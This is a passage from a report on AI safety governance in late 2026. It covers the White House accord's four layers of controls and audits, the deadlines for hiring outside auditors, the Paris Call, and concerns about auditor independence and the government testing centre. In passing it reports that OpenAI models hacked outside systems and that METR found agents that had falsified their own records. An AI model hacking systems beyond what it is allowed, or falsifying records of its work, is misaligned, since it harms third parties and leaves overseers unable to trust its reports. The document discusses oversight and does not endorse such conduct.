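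Goodfire raises a different difficulty at OpenAI. Helping a company fix its product is a different job from telling the public whether the fixes worked, but OpenAI counted specialists doing either job as embedded assessors. Goodfire's researchers will use its software to look inside models during training and help find faults, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who will use the results to make the models safer. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. He was still glad OpenAI was getting the help, as anyone who will use its models should be.

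## The White House accord and the deadline for hiring auditors, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after promising to let evaluators work inside their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a broader promise in Washington, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each signer to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. (President Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which had disclosed far less outside testing, also signed. In December the White House announced a deadline for hiring the auditors, but hardly anyone outside the companies could say what the auditors would do.

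### What the companies signed

The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build their own models, did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

The text asks each company for four "layers of controls and audits":

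1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments", in the wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. These assessments cover the same controls as the internal team's checks.
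4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company acts on them.

The outside auditors therefore assess the company's controls rather than test new models. The 2023 White House commitments tied outside testing to major public releases. The accord does not, but it also covers training, where the attack on Hugging Face began. An auditor could examine the kind of monitoring that failed to alert OpenAI's leaders in time.

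There was also new evidence that an internal team isn't enough. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). An auditor who reports to an independent board committee could at least get a warning to the board even if executives dismissed it.

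Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). However, the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

### A Senate bill fails on the same day

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill on mandatory safety reviews. He asked for unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until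 after the elections on 3 November.

We can't tell from one objection how many senators would have voted for the bill, and there is no evidence that the accord prompted the objection. But talks on a separate bipartisan bill had also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the elections. So at the end of September, American companies had a new voluntary promise about outside assessment and no federal law requiring it.

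People at the centre of the accord already disagreed about its purpose. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled. A lawmaker who agrees with Amodei can put the accord's third layer in a bill, knowing that six companies have already accepted the principle, while one who agrees with Sacks can cite the same text as a reason not to legislate.

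### The first dates

In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it, Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The task force soon told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

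On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The White House listed Musk's company as SpaceX this time.

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Sign up an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
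| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to get independent board members together to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027, as a target only |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards an auditor would normally check against. The board committee could also meet before those standards exist and before the auditor has found anything. One advantage of hiring early is that the auditor can criticise the draft standards while they are still easy to change, but an auditor who helps write them then has to judge its own work.

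The wording has also changed since September. The accord called for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's December statement, which has the companies "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The statement leaves out "independent" and "or evaluator", and gives the auditor the same vague task as the internal team. The White House may only have been summarising, and nothing suggests that it meant to replace the accord's text. Still, METR has spent years explaining that it is not an auditor, and a company that works with METR now has to guess whether that work counts.

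OpenAI seems to think such work counts, since it has presented its pilots with embedded evaluators as fulfilling an agreement with the White House. If the task force agrees, OpenAI and Anthropic may not need to hire anyone new by the end of the month. A company with no such arrangement has more to do to meet the deadline.

A company that misses the dates faces no penalty, as Faisal points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The FTC can already act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. That power would be of little use against a company that hired an auditor but gave it very little to do.

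### How two companies could both comply

Suppose a company signs a contract on 30 December with a consulting firm that helped design its monitoring system. The firm checks whether the system is running, but not whether it catches anything. The company releases three models before the firm finishes the audit the following autumn and reports privately to the board.

A second company brings in an evaluator with no commercial ties to it, gives the evaluator access to its incident logs and training records, and delays the release of its next model until the evaluation is finished. The company then publishes the evaluator's report, including the parts it disagrees with.

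Both companies could say they had met the deadline. The accord requires an independent assessor but doesn't define independence or specify which records the assessor may see. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the announced commitments requires a company to publish the findings or to delay a release until it has them.

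Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes much the same complaint about who qualifies and how companies should handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and an independent check on the quality of each assessment. She also wants the report to state what the assessor left out, because customers may otherwise take a narrow finding as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Her proposals are still sensible, and most of them would apply to METR as much as to an accountant.

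She also points out that the work requires two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither is automatically qualified to do the other's job. In the Hugging Face investigation, for instance, METR found agents that had falsified their own records, which a reviewer used to ordinary company logs might not think to look for. Assurance firms can draw on decades of professional rules on conflicts of interest, while METR has had to work out its own.

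One attempt to combine the two already exists. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large corporations. AIUC and the American accountants' professional body now pair its certification with SOC 2, a common examination of how a company protects its customers' data. The package includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The signers could buy it ready-made before the deadline. It would be a more doubtful choice for the accord's harder subjects, such as whether a developer can catch an unreleased model misbehaving during training, because an auditor would need much deeper access to the developer's systems to check that than to test a finished agent.

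### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

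The Paris Call is weaker than the accord on outside scrutiny. Companies promise to test "where appropriate," so a company can skip testing and still comply by deciding that it wasn't appropriate, much as it could under the Seoul commitments of 2024. The accord has no such exception, and its signers now have a deadline for hiring auditors.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Google and Meta signed only the Washington one, and Microsoft signed only the Paris one. All five companies have publicly endorsed some kind of outside check within six weeks, though not the same kind. A company that operates in both places can cite whichever document is less demanding.

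### An expectation, or only a word?

In 2022, outside evaluation of a frontier model before release depended on OpenAI inviting a small nonprofit. In 2026, an American president who had resisted new AI rules asked six companies to accept outside assessment, and they did. The six included Meta and xAI, neither of which appeared in miclchen's list of disclosed testing times. Any of the six would now find it hard to argue that outside assessment of a frontier developer must cause unacceptable risk or delay.

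The hiring deadline also makes this commitment easier to check. Many earlier promises were worded so loosely that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them, but on 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. A company that can't answer will look worse if its rivals can. Companies that stayed silent in the past usually didn't face that pressure.

But much of this may only put existing practice into writing. Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's measures. The accord also doesn't guarantee auditors the right to see inconvenient records or any protection from the client, though the word "auditor" suggests both. METR's agreement with Anthropic offers part of this, and OpenAI's pilots offer less. In Gujarat, every heavily polluting factory had an auditor, but many of the reports were false.

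This second reading matters more to a customer or official who has to rely on an auditor's report. The companies have accepted outside audits but haven't agreed on what the auditors should see. The contracts will be better evidence of that than the announcements. If the companies publish their auditors' scope, access and right to report, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in part for their embedded evaluators, the accord could improve on what came before. If they publish only their auditors' names, outsiders will know little more than they did in September.

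### Who writes the standards

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They know more than anyone else about how these systems fail, so it would be foolish to leave them out. The usual objection is that large companies that help write the rules can base them on what they already do and leave smaller rivals to pay for catching up.

Audit costs could have this effect. If a thorough audit cost $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a startup with $20 million would spend 10%. Desai warns that an assessment too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market, and suggests matching requirements to risk. California partly avoided the problem by applying its rules on outside evaluation only to large developers.

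For now, the accord places no burden on companies that haven't signed it. The objection will carry more weight if customers start to demand the same audits or if the government makes the accord law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering doing so. The more immediate danger is that the six companies settle on standards that none of them finds difficult to meet. Each will probably have set its own minimum by the end of January, and the others have little reason to criticise it if they want the same leniency. Someone with technical knowledge and no product to sell would have to push for stricter standards.

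### The White House and the testing centre

The obvious candidate is the US government's own testing centre, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has tested unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet it had no role in Trump's June order on AI, and the Commerce Department would not discuss why, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The newsletter also quotes an argument that government testing should be strengthened because AI companies have good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

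In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The story relied on unnamed sources and said the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

A president is entitled to know what government testers find, particularly about weapons and cyberattacks, and a reporting line doesn't prove that anyone has changed a result. But the White House has a stake in these companies' success and has been in open conflict with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department in effect forced the company to withdraw two models, and Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement. Political pressure could lead testers to go easy on a company the president likes or exaggerate the danger from one he doesn't. Companies might then hesitate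 to hand over unreleased models, and the public would have less reason to believe a favourable result. Such pressure is harder to rule out under an informal arrangement, which may leave no record of what the White House asked the testers to do.
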